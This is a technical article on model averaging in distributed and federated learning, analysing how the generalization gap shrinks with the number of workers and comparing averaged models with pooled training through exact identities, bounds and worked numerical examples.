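# Model averaging in distributed learning: how the generalization gap changes with the number of workers

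## Workers, shards and the three comparisons

Model averaging trains a single machine-learning model on data stored across several machines. Each machine trains its own copy of the model on its own data. A server then takes the arithmetic mean of the copies, parameter by parameter. The machines share only their models, so the training examples stay where they are.

A trained model tends to do better on the examples it trained on than on new ones, and the difference usually shrinks as the training set grows. Every example contributes to an averaged model, but each example shaped only one of the copies. The averaged model might generalize like a model trained on one machine's data, like a model trained on all the data, or better than either. Which of these happens depends on how the machines train and, to a surprising extent, on which two numbers one compares.

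### The setting

There are $K$ workers, each a machine or device that trains on its own data. Workers are also called clients, nodes, agents or replicas. Worker $k$ holds a shard of $n$ examples, $z_{k,1}, \dots, z_{k,n}$, and the shards do not overlap. In the simplest case all $nK$ examples are independent draws from one distribution $\mathcal D$. A model is a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters, and a loss function $\ell(w; z) \ge 0$ measures how badly model $w$ does on example $z$.

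The workers train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step a worker picks an example, or a small batch of them, from its shard, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the parameters a little way against it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; z),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After $H$ such local steps the workers send in their models $w_1, \dots, w_K$, and the server forms the averaged model

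$$\bar w = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k .$$

A round is one cycle of local training and averaging, and $R$ is the number of rounds. In one-round averaging ($R = 1$), each worker trains to the end alone and the server averages the models once. With more rounds, the workers start each new round from the averaged model. Yagli, Dytso and Poor (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, call the one-round case "distributed learning" and use "federated" only for many rounds. Other authors call the one-round case "one-shot federated learning".

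The standard many-round algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for training on phones. With equal shards and every worker taking part, it runs as follows:

```
choose a starting model w
repeat for R rounds:
    the server sends w to all K workers
    each worker k, in parallel:
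        w_k ← w
        repeat H times:
            take a batch b from shard k
            w_k ← w_k − η · (mean gradient of the loss on b at w_k)
        send w_k to the server
    w ← (w_1 + ... + w_K) / K
```

In the original version, a worker makes $E$ passes over its shard in batches of $B$ examples, so $H = En/B$. The server also contacts only a random fraction of the phones in each round, and weights each model by the number of examples it was trained on. McMahan and colleagues credit earlier groups with averaging perceptrons and speech-recognition networks, on at most 16 machines with fast connections.

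When $H = 1$, FedAvg is equivalent to ordinary SGD on all the data. The workers start from the same $w$, so the mean of their $K$ steps is one step along the mean gradient, which is the step a single machine would take on their $K$ batches combined. Any difference between averaging and training on a single machine therefore comes from the workers taking several steps without averaging in between. One-round averaging is the extreme case, since the workers average only once, after their last step.

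Papers also differ in how a worker uses its shard from round to round. In FedAvg, the worker reuses the whole shard every round. Yagli and colleagues instead split each shard into one part per round and use each part only in that round. *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning* (Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues, 2024) does the same. With this split and a fixed shard size, a larger $R$ means more frequent averaging but no more data, which matters a good deal when plotting the gap against $R$.

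### Why split the data at all

*A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) gives two main reasons for distributing learning: to share the computation for exceptionally large models, and to cope with privacy concerns or limits on communication. Phones are the classic example of the second, since what people type on them includes passwords and private messages. McMahan and colleagues also took into account upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and phones that would join in only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Computation was hardly a constraint, because a phone's processor is fast and its own dataset is small. FedAvg therefore has each phone take many local steps per round, to reduce the number of communication rounds.

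Medicine has a similar problem with different causes. The total number of patients may be large, but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes how their records are scattered across many health systems, and how cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to collect in one place.

Keeping the examples local does not make the exchanged models anonymous. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, available from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), advises against assuming that either the exchanged data or the finished models are anonymous. For example, McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple model built on word counts, the nonzero entries of a user's gradient reveal exactly which words that user has entered.

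### Risks and gaps

A worker model's training risk is its average loss on its own shard, and its population risk is its expected loss on a new example.

$$\hat L_k(w_k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w_k; z_{k,i}), \qquad L(w_k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D}\, \ell(w_k; z)$$

The generalization gap of worker $k$ is the difference, $g_k = L(w_k) - \hat L_k(w_k)$. For the averaged model the training risk runs over all the shards:

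$$\hat L(\bar w) = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\bar w; z_{k,i}), \qquad \bar g = L(\bar w) - \hat L(\bar w).$$

Pooled training means training one model, $w_{\text{pool}}$, on all $nK$ examples in one place. Its gap follows the same formula, $g_{\text{pool}} = L(w_{\text{pool}}) - \hat L(w_{\text{pool}})$.

Computing $L$ requires knowing $\mathcal D$, so experimenters estimate it by the loss on held-out test data. Many papers call the gap "generalization error", and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) subtract in the opposite order in *Train faster, generalize better*, which flips its sign. If the workers' distributions differ, "a new example" becomes ambiguous. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* that it may come from a worker that took part in training or from one that did not.

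The excess risk of a model is $L(w) - L(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the model with the lowest population risk in the class. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, split it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w) - L(w^*)] = \mathbb{E}[L(w) - \hat L(w)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat L(w) - \hat L(w^*)].$$

The equation holds because $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, so on average its training risk equals its population risk. The right side contains the expected gap and a term that Lei and colleagues call the optimization error, which compares the model's fit to the training data with that of $w^*$. A training method can reduce the gap but increase the optimization error by as much or more. As an extreme example, a model that ignores its training data has an expected gap of zero but is useless.

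Theorems about these quantities usually put conditions on the loss. A loss is convex in $w$ if it never rises above the line segment between any two points on its graph, so the loss at an average of parameter vectors is at most the average of their losses. It is Lipschitz with constant $G$ if moving the parameters a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Gr$. It is smooth with constant $\alpha$ if the same move changes the gradient by at most $\alpha r$. The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so theorems that assume convexity do not apply to it.

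### Three comparisons

"Averaging improves generalization" can mean at least three different things, and papers often run them together.

One comparison is whether the averaged model's gap $\bar g$ is smaller than the mean worker gap, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k$. *Improved Information Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Barnes, Dytso and Poor, 2022) proves that it is never larger if the loss is convex and each worker fully minimizes its own training risk. By convexity, the averaged model's population risk is at most the mean of the workers' population risks. Its training risk is at least the mean of the workers' training risks, because on each shard it can fit no better than the worker model that minimized the loss there. Both effects reduce the gap, but only the lower population risk is useful.

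A different claim is that $\bar g$ is smaller than $g_{\text{pool}}$. The averaged and pooled models both use all $nK$ examples, so this comparison isolates the effect of splitting the data. A result in which averaging divides the gap by $K$ is relative to the mean worker gap. It does not establish that $\bar g$ is smaller than $g_{\text{pool}}$, because pooled training uses $K$ times as much data as each worker and may well divide the gap by $K$ too.

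Then there are the population risks themselves, $L(\bar w)$ against $L(w_{\text{pool}})$ and against the mean of the $L(w_k)$. Someone who has to choose a model to deploy cares about these, and the ranking by gap need not agree with them. The following losses are invented, with 0.25 as the lowest population risk that any model in the class can reach:

| Model | Training risk | Population risk (test loss) | Gap | Excess risk |
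|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker models (mean) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Averaged model | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Pooled model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The averaged model has the smallest gap of all, and its test loss is still well above that of the pooled model. It simply fits the training data worse. Sefidgaran, Chor and Zaidi (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Bounds on Generalization Error for Distributed Learning*, write the averaged model's population risk as a sum that makes the loss easy to locate:

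$$L(\bar w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat L_k(w_k) \; + \; \bar g \; + \; \Big[\hat L(\bar w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat L_k(w_k)\Big].$$

With the invented numbers this is $0.38 = 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.22$. The bracket is the training loss that averaging adds, because each worker's model fits its own shard closely but the average of the models does not keep that fit. Sefidgaran and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by a hyperplane. The averaged model had a smaller gap than the pooled one but a higher population risk.

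### Exact gaps, bounds and measurements

Some claims about the gap give its exact value, many more give an upper bound, and others report a measurement from experiments.

The expected generalization gap can rarely be calculated exactly, but Barnes and colleagues use a case where the calculation is easy. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and the loss is the squared distance. Each worker's model is the mean of its shard, so the averaged model is the mean of all $nK$ points. Its expected loss is $\sigma^2 d\,(1 + \frac{1}{nK})$ on a new point and $\sigma^2 d\,(1 - \frac{1}{nK})$ on the training points. The training loss is lower because including a point in the mean shifts the mean slightly towards that point. The expected gap is therefore exactly $2\sigma^2 d/(nK)$.

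A single worker's expected gap is $2\sigma^2 d/n$, which is $K$ times that of the averaged model. Pooled training computes the same mean of the same points as averaging does, so its gap and population risk equal those of the averaged model.

An upper bound guarantees that the gap does not exceed some number. Each inequality in a proof loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the technique. For the Gaussian example, Barnes and colleagues compare two bounds with the exact value. Treating the whole system, from the shards to the final average, as a single algorithm gives a bound of about $\sigma^2 d\sqrt{2/(nK)}$. Following each worker's contribution separately gives about $(\sigma^2 d/K)\sqrt{2/n}$. For 10 workers with 100 examples each and $\sigma^2 d = 1$, the bounds are about 0.045 and 0.014, while the true gap is 0.002.

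Suppose someone applies the single-algorithm bound to pooled training and the worker-by-worker bound to averaging. Averaging then appears to generalize three times better, although the two models are identical. A smaller upper bound establishes a smaller gap only if it lies below the other gap's exact value, or below a proven lower bound on it. This mistake is easy to make because researchers often use the upper bound in place of the gap itself. *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the bound as the index researchers usually use for an algorithm's ability to generalize. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their high-probability bound, with one worker, does not recover the best known bound for pooled support vector machines.

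A measured gap is the test loss minus the training loss in actual runs. Unlike a bound, it has no slack, but it does have sampling noise and applies only to the data, models and step sizes that the experimenters tried. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2024) plot the computed bound and the gap estimated from 100 simulated runs in separate panels, so a reader can check whether the two follow the same trend, which is about the most that can be expected of a loose bound.

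Researchers explain the benefit of averaging in different ways. Some calculate how far a single shard can move the mean of $K$ models. Others bound the generalization gap using the information that trained models carry about their data, or using stability, which is how little a trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Statisticians have long studied averaging as a way to cancel the workers' random errors, but not the errors they all share. For neural networks, the explanations depend on the workers' shared starting point and on how flat the loss is around the point where training ends.

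## One round of averaging: when the gap is divided by the number of workers

One-round averaging is the easiest case to analyse, because each worker's model depends only on that worker's own shard. For one family of losses the effect on the gap is known exactly. Barnes and colleagues prove that the averaged model's expected gap equals the mean worker gap divided by the number of workers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] = \frac{1}{K} \cdot \left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[g_k] \right).$$

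With ten workers, averaging removes exactly nine tenths of the generalization gap. But this result compares the averaged model with the individual workers' models, not with a model trained on the pooled data, and it holds only for a narrow family of losses.

### Bregman losses

Take a function $F$ that is differentiable and strictly convex, which means its graph curves upwards everywhere, and draw the tangent plane to the graph at a point $q$. The Bregman divergence $D_F(p, q)$ is the height of the graph above that plane at another point $p$:

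$$D_F(p, q) = F(p) - \big[\, F(q) + \langle p - q,\, \nabla F(q) \rangle \,\big],$$

where the square bracket is the height of the plane at $p$.

The divergence is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Choosing $F(p) = \|p\|^2$ gives the squared distance $\|p - q\|^2$. Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

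The exact result requires a loss of the form $\ell(w; z) = D_F(w, z)$, which compares the parameter vector directly with the data point. The two must therefore have the same number of coordinates, as Wang, Long and Mao (2025) point out in *Generalization in Federated Learning*. Mean estimation fits this form because the estimate and the data are in the same space, but image classification does not, because a classifier's parameters are not an estimate of an image.

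### Why the factor is 1/K

The proof starts with a single worker. Replace example $i$ in worker $k$'s shard by a fresh draw $z'_{k,i}$ from the same distribution, train again, and write $w_k^{(i)}$ for the new model. The original model $w_k$ never saw $z'_{k,i}$, so its expected loss there is its expected population risk. The retrained model did see $z'_{k,i}$, so its expected loss there is the same as the original model's expected loss on its own $i$-th training example. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the shard gives the gap:

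$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_k; z'_{k,i}) - \ell(w_k^{(i)}; z'_{k,i})\big].$$

This formula, the leave-one-out expansion, holds for any loss. It expresses the gap as the amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that example.

Now put in the Bregman loss. The terms that involve only $z'_{k,i}$ appear in both losses and cancel. That leaves $F(w_k)$ and $F(w_k^{(i)})$, along with the terms linear in the parameters. In any one run $F(w_k)$ and $F(w_k^{(i)})$ differ, but both models come from the same training method applied to $n$ independent draws from $\mathcal D$. Their expectations are equal, so they cancel as well. Only the linear terms survive:

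$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle \nabla F(z'_{k,i}),\; w_k^{(i)} - w_k \big\rangle .$$

The same steps apply to the averaged model, this time with $nK$ examples to replace. Replacing an example on worker $k$ changes $w_k$ and leaves the other $K - 1$ models as they were. The average therefore moves by only $(w_k^{(i)} - w_k)/K$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle \nabla F(z'_{k,i}),\; \frac{w_k^{(i)} - w_k}{K} \Big\rangle = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[g_k].$$

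The factor $1/K^2$ stands in front of a sum of $K$ gaps, so the result is $1/K$ times their mean.

This argument holds however the workers train. They may stop early, use different methods, or not minimize anything at all. The proof does require that one worker's examples not influence another worker's model. This condition fails from the second round on, because every worker then starts from an average of models trained on all the shards. *More Communication Does Not Result in Smaller Generalization Error in Federated Learning* (Chor, Sefidgaran and Zaidi, 2023) analyzes many rounds and obtains the same identity in the one-round case.

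There is another way to see the result. For the squared distance, $\nabla F(z) = 2z$, and the surviving terms add up to a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(z_{k,i},\, w_k),$$

summed over coordinates. The gap measures how strongly the model follows its own training examples. Each example has the same covariance with its worker's model as before and none with the others, so its covariance with the average is $K$ times smaller. Statisticians have long used a formula of this kind for regression. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write the difference between prediction error and training error, which they call optimism, as twice the average covariance between each response and its fitted value, for inputs that stay fixed.

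### The Gaussian mean, with numbers

In the Gaussian example, where each worker estimates a mean by averaging its shard, a worker's expected gap is $2\sigma^2 d/n$ and the averaged model's is $2\sigma^2 d/(nK)$, just as the identity requires. With $d = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 20$, the expected losses are:

| Workers averaged | Training risk | Population risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
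| 10 | 9.95 | 10.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.995 | 10.005 | 0.01 |

Averaging ten models lowers the gap by 0.9. Half of the reduction comes from a 0.45 fall in test loss and half from a 0.45 rise in training loss. The training loss rises because each worker's is measured only on its own 20 examples, while the averaged model's is measured on all 200. A worker model does no better on the other 180 examples than on new data, so its average loss over all 200 is 10.4, compared with 9.95 for the averaged model.

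Going from ten workers to a hundred divides the gap by ten again, but lowers the test loss by only 0.045. No estimate can have a test loss below 10, because the scatter of the data alone contributes that much.

Training on the pooled data would give the same values in every row of this table, since it produces the same model here. The factor $1/K$ comes from having $K$ times as much data.

The identity also describes expected values, and single runs vary widely around them. With ten workers, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.32 across runs, three times its expected value, so it is often negative. An experimenter would need hundreds of runs to see the factor of ten clearly.

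### A case where averaging and pooling differ

The two models coincide for the squared distance because its minimizer is an arithmetic mean. For other Bregman losses they can differ, though the identity still holds. For example, if the data are positive numbers and $F(p) = p \log p - p$, the loss is $w \log(w/z) - w + z$. A worker that minimizes this loss on its shard gets the geometric mean of its examples. The server then takes the arithmetic mean of $K$ geometric means, which is generally not the geometric mean of all the data.

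Suppose $\log z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and ten workers hold five examples each. The expected gap is 0.221 for a single worker and 0.0221 for the averaged model, exactly ten times smaller. Pooled training on the same 50 examples has a smaller gap, 0.0202, and a lower excess risk, about 0.010 against 0.017 for the averaged model. The geometric mean of five examples tends to be too high, and averaging more of these means does not correct that.

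So the $1/K$ identity is compatible with averaging being equal to pooled training, as in the Gaussian case, and with its being somewhat worse.

### A claimed factor of 1/K²

Gholami and Seferoglu (2024), in *Differentiated Aggregation to Improve Generalization in Federated Learning*, argue for a faster rate. They assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, and that each worker minimizes its training risk. Write $\kappa$ for the ratio of the smoothness constant to the strong-convexity constant. With equally weighted workers, their bound is

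$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[ \frac{\kappa}{K^2}\,\mathbb{E}[g_k] + \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{K}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\delta_k]\;\mathbb{E}[g_k]}\, \right],$$

where $\delta_k$ is the training loss of the averaged model on shard $k$ minus that of worker $k$'s own model. Gholami and Seferoglu treat $\delta_k$ as a measure of heterogeneity and drop the term when all workers draw from the same distribution. What remains falls as $1/K^2$. They call this interesting because the growth of the combined dataset would lead one to expect only $1/K$.

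The Gaussian example meets all the bound's assumptions, with $\kappa = 1$, so it can serve as a check. For ten workers, the first term is 0.01 and the true gap is 0.1, so the first term alone cannot be an upper bound. The averaged model's training loss exceeds the workers' by 0.45, which makes the second term about 0.134. The whole bound is then about 0.144, which is above the true gap.

Shards drawn from the same distribution still contain different examples, so each worker's model fits its own shard better than the averaged model does. As $K$ grows, $\delta_k$ in this example settles near $\sigma^2 d/n$ instead of going to zero, and the second term falls only as $1/K$. The inequality holds here, but it does not give the $1/K^2$ rate inferred from it. Wang and colleagues build on the same technique and also connect the corresponding term in their bound with heterogeneity.

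### Linear prediction

Most supervised learning predicts a response $y$ from an input $x$. A linear model predicts $w^\top x$, and the natural Bregman loss $\ell(w; (x, y)) = D_F(w^\top x,\, y)$ compares this prediction with the response. With $F(p) = p^2$, this is ordinary least squares. This case would be far more useful than estimating a mean, since the number of parameters no longer has to match the dimension of the response.

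In *Improved Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Distributed, Federated, and Iterative Learning*, the journal version of their paper, Barnes, Dytso and Poor (2022) state the identity for this case as well. They write out the proof only for the loss $D_F(w, z)$ and describe the two proofs as nearly identical.

One step does not carry over, however. The nonlinear terms are now $F(w^\top x')$ and $F(w^{(i)\top} x')$, where $x'$ is the input of the replacement example. The model $w$ has never seen $x'$, whereas $w^{(i)}$ trained on it. Their expectations need not agree, because a fitted model can behave differently at the inputs it was fitted to. The difference,

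$$A(w) = \mathbb{E}\,F(w^\top x_{\text{new}}) - \mathbb{E}\,F(w^\top x_{\text{train}}),$$

stays in the gap. Averaging divides the linear part by $K$ exactly as before, so the averaged gap is at most $1/K$ of the mean worker gap only if $A(\bar w)$ is at most $1/K$ of the mean of the $A(w_k)$.

For least squares one can check whether this condition holds. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that least-squares predictions vary at least as much at new inputs as at the training inputs, provided the noise is independent of the inputs. Call the difference the excess variance, $V^+$. If the true relationship is linear, with noise variance $s^2$, then $A(w_k) = V^+$ and a worker's expected gap is

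$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac{2 s^2 d}{n} + V^+ .$$

For the averaged model one can expand the square in $A(\bar w)$. The other workers' models are independent of worker $k$'s inputs, so they contribute nothing to the difference, and worker $k$'s own share carries the factor $1/K$ twice:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{2 s^2 d}{n} + \frac{1}{K^2}\, V^+ .$$

Since $V^+$ is nonnegative, the averaged gap is at most $1/K$ of the worker gap. The equality in the journal version is therefore not exact for least squares, but it can only overestimate the averaged gap, so it still holds as an upper bound.

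For some linear methods, the averaged gap can be more than $1/K$ of the worker gap. One example is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the least-squares loss. Rosset and Tibshirani found that its excess variance is negative when the penalty is heavy. Dividing a negative term by $K^2$ instead of $K$ leaves it closer to zero, which raises the averaged gap above $1/K$ of the worker gap.

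Whether the result applies also depends on the loss used to measure the gap. Barnes and colleagues note that the workers may train by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, before the server averages their models. The result then applies to the gap in squared loss, for example, but not to the gap in the logistic loss that the workers minimized.

### The regression simulation

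Barnes and colleagues tested their bound on a very simple regression. Each worker has $n = 10$ data points with a single input, $y = x w_0 + \text{noise}$. The input, the noise and the true slope $w_0$ are all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and all workers share the same $w_0$. Each worker fits its slope by least squares, and the server averages the slopes. They varied $K$, estimated the true gap from 10,000 trials at each stage of the calculation, and compared it with the single-algorithm and worker-by-worker upper bounds. The worker-by-worker bound was much closer to the true gap and fell faster as $K$ grew.

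In this set-up the formulas above give the true gap without any simulation. For normal inputs and one parameter, $V^+ = \frac{1}{n-2} - \frac{1}{n}$, which is 0.025 for $n = 10$. The pooled model is a single regression on all $10K$ points. With ten workers:

| Model | Training risk | Population risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker models (mean) | 0.900 | 1.125 | 0.225 |
| Averaged model | 0.9923 | 1.0125 | 0.0203 |
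| Pooled model | 0.9900 | 1.0102 | 0.0202 |

The averaged gap is about a tenth lower than the 0.0225 that exact division by ten would give, and only slightly larger than the pooled gap. The simulation supports the $1/K$ rate relative to the workers' gap. It compares the averaged model's gap with two bounds, so it provides no evidence on whether averaging generalizes better than pooled training.

### Convex losses in general

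Guarantees are weaker for losses outside the Bregman family. For convex losses, the earlier result still applies: the averaged model's gap never exceeds the workers' mean gap, provided each worker fully minimizes its training risk. Unlike the $1/K$ identity, this bound holds for every dataset, not just in expectation. But it does not improve as workers join, and Barnes and colleagues point out that it shows no gain from having $nK$ examples instead of $n$.

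The Gaussian example shows where the proof loses the gain from averaging. The proof replaces the averaged model's population risk, 10.05, with the mean of the workers' population risks, 10.5, which ignores how far the workers' errors cancel. It also replaces the averaged model's training risk, 9.95, with the mean of the workers' own training minima, 9.5. Each replacement adds 0.45 to the bound, so a true gap of 0.1 is only guaranteed to be at most 1.0. The convexity argument is valid, but it gives the same bound for averaging ten models as for using one.

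### Lipschitz losses and arbitrary models

Barnes and colleagues recover a factor of $1/K$ for much more general models, including neural networks, by bounding the gap instead of calculating it. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters with constant $G$. Suppose also that each worker's model lies, on average, within a distance $\sigma_0$ of its expected value: $\mathbb{E}\,\|w_k - \mathbb{E}[w_k]\| \le \sigma_0$. Then

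$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{2 G \sigma_0}{K}.$$

The proof begins with the leave-one-out expansion again. Replacing one example on worker $k$ moves the average by $\|w_k^{(i)} - w_k\|/K$, and the loss can change by at most $G$ times that distance. So far this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{G}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\|w_k^{(i)} - w_k\| .$$

The last step uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between the two models by the sum of their distances from $\mathbb{E}[w_k]$. This bound is valid but loose. The models $w_k$ and $w_k^{(i)}$ share all but one of their training examples and usually lie close together, but their distances from $\mathbb{E}[w_k]$ reflect the randomness of all $n$ examples in the shard.

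A one-dimensional Gaussian mean shows the cost. Let the loss be the absolute distance $|w - z|$, which is Lipschitz with $G = 1$. Filatrella and colleagues calculate the exact gap for a mean of Gaussian data under a Lipschitz loss. In the simplest case, where all workers draw from one distribution, it is very nearly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma/(nK)$. For ten workers with 100 examples each and $\sigma = 1$:

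| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact gap of the averaged model | 0.0008 |
| Bound before the triangle inequality | 0.0011 |
| Exact gap of one worker | 0.0080 |
| Bound after the triangle inequality | 0.0160 |

Before the triangle inequality is applied, the bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. Afterwards it is too large by a factor of $2\sqrt n$, which is 20 here. With ten workers, the bound is then twice the actual gap of a single worker, so although it falls as $1/K$, it does not show that averaging ten models reduces the gap. In this example, the bound drops below a single worker's gap only when there are more than $2\sqrt n$ workers, so at least 21.

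The lost factor of $\sqrt n$ comes from this proof, not from the Lipschitz assumption. Filatrella and colleagues also have a general bound for Lipschitz losses, which measures how much the distribution of the final model shifts once we know which of two candidate examples was in the training set. Here that bound also gives 0.0011, so it keeps the correct dependence on both $n$ and $K$.

With neural networks, $\sigma_0$ may not shrink as $n$ grows, because it also includes any randomness in the training itself. Two networks that start from different random parameters may end far apart however many examples they see. The bound then stays large unless $K$ is also large.

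## Information bounds and the claim that averaging beats pooled training

The $1/K$ results compare the averaged model with the workers' own models. Some researchers make the bolder claim that splitting the same $nK$ examples among workers gives a smaller gap than training on all of them at once. Sefidgaran and colleagues argue this for support vector machines (SVMs), based on a theorem and an experiment.

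In one-round averaging, an example can affect the final model only through one of the $K$ workers, whose model has a weight of $1/K$. The final model might therefore depend less on any particular example than a pooled model would. Researchers make this idea precise by measuring how much information a trained model contains about its training data.

### Why a model that retains little has a small gap

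Mutual information measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. For a model $w$ and its training data $S$ it is

$$I(w; S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(w, S)}{p(w)\,p(S)}\right],$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero when the model ignores the data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

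If $w$ were independent of a training example $z_i$, that example would be as good as new data, and the model's expected loss on it would equal the expected population risk. So there can be no gap without dependence. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan turns this into a bound. For a fresh example $z'$ and any $t > 0$,

$$-t\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(w; z_i)] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\,\ell(w; z')}\big] \le I(w; z_i).$$

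Suppose the loss on fresh examples is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\tau$, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies, with $\tau = 1/2$. The logarithm is then at most $-t\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(w; z')] + t^2\tau^2/2$, and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(w; z')] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(w; z_i)] \le \frac{I(w; z_i)}{t} + \frac{t\,\tau^2}{2}.$$

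The best choice of $t$ makes the right side $\tau\sqrt{2 I(w; z_i)}$. Averaging over the $n$ examples gives a bound on the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tau\sqrt{2 I(w; z_i)} \le \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\, I(w; S)}{n}}.$$

For example, if training consists of picking one of 1,024 fixed models, the choice carries at most 10 bits of information about the data. With 1,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalization gap is at most 0.059.

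A model can carry a great deal of information about its training data and still have a small generalization gap. When training is deterministic and the parameters are continuous, $I(w; S)$ is usually infinite. The sample mean of Gaussian data is one such model, and its gap is tiny. The example-by-example bound stays finite in this case because each data point contributes only a small part of the mean.

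### The whole system as one algorithm

Yagli and colleagues applied this method to averaging by treating everything between the shards and the final model as a single algorithm. For equal shards and sub-Gaussian losses, their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau\sqrt{2\, I(\bar w; z_{k,i})}.$$

The information bound holds for any way of combining the workers' models and does not explicitly use the fact that the server averages them. Any benefit of averaging must therefore appear in the bound's information terms.

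In the Gaussian example, each term is $I(\bar w; z_{k,i}) = \frac d2 \log\frac{nK}{nK-1}$, exactly as for a mean computed from the pooled data, and the generalization gaps are also equal. Yagli and colleagues conclude that distributing the task does not widen the gap in this example, but they do not claim that it helps.

They did find an advantage in privacy. They measure privacy leakage as the information the final model gives about one example to someone who already knows the rest of that worker's shard. For pooled training in the Gaussian example the leakage is infinite, because such a person can work out the missing point exactly. For averaging it is

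$$\frac d2 \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{n(K-1)}\right),$$

which is about 0.0006 nats for ten workers with 100 one-dimensional examples each. The other workers' data act as noise. This protects the data only from someone who sees the averaged model alone, however. The server also receives each worker's own model, which has no such noise.

### An extra factor of 1/K

The averaged model depends on a worker's shard only through that worker's model, so $I(\bar w; z_{k,i}) \le I(w_k; z_{k,i})$. This inequality is useful because privacy rules and slow connections limit what each worker sends. But substituting $I(w_k; z_{k,i})$ into the single-algorithm bound gives only the bound for an individual worker, without the gain from having $K$ shards.

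Barnes and colleagues avoid this loss by using the structure of the average first. For the Bregman losses $D_F(w, z)$, the averaged model's gap is $1/K$ times the mean worker gap. Applying the information bound to each worker then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\, I(w_k; S_k)}{n}},$$

where $S_k$ is worker $k$'s shard.

For linear prediction, the derivation needs the extra condition on how models behave at new and at training inputs. In a later revision of their conference paper, Barnes and colleagues state this condition as an assumption and claim only an upper bound. They checked it for least squares by simulation and found no violation, but did not determine when it holds in general. The least-squares formula derived earlier agrees with their simulations.

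The first corollary is for private training. A worker's training method is $\varepsilon$-locally differentially private if changing the shard never changes the probability of any resulting model by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. The logarithm in the definition of mutual information then never exceeds $\varepsilon$, so $I(w_k; S_k) \le \varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, Barnes and colleagues prove the sharper limit $(e-1)\varepsilon^2$. Together these give

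$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{\tau}{K}\sqrt{\frac{2\min\{\varepsilon,\, (e-1)\varepsilon^2\}}{n}}.$$

A limit on communication works in a similar way. If each worker can send only $B$ bits, its model has at most $2^B$ possible values and carries at most $B \log 2$ nats. Then

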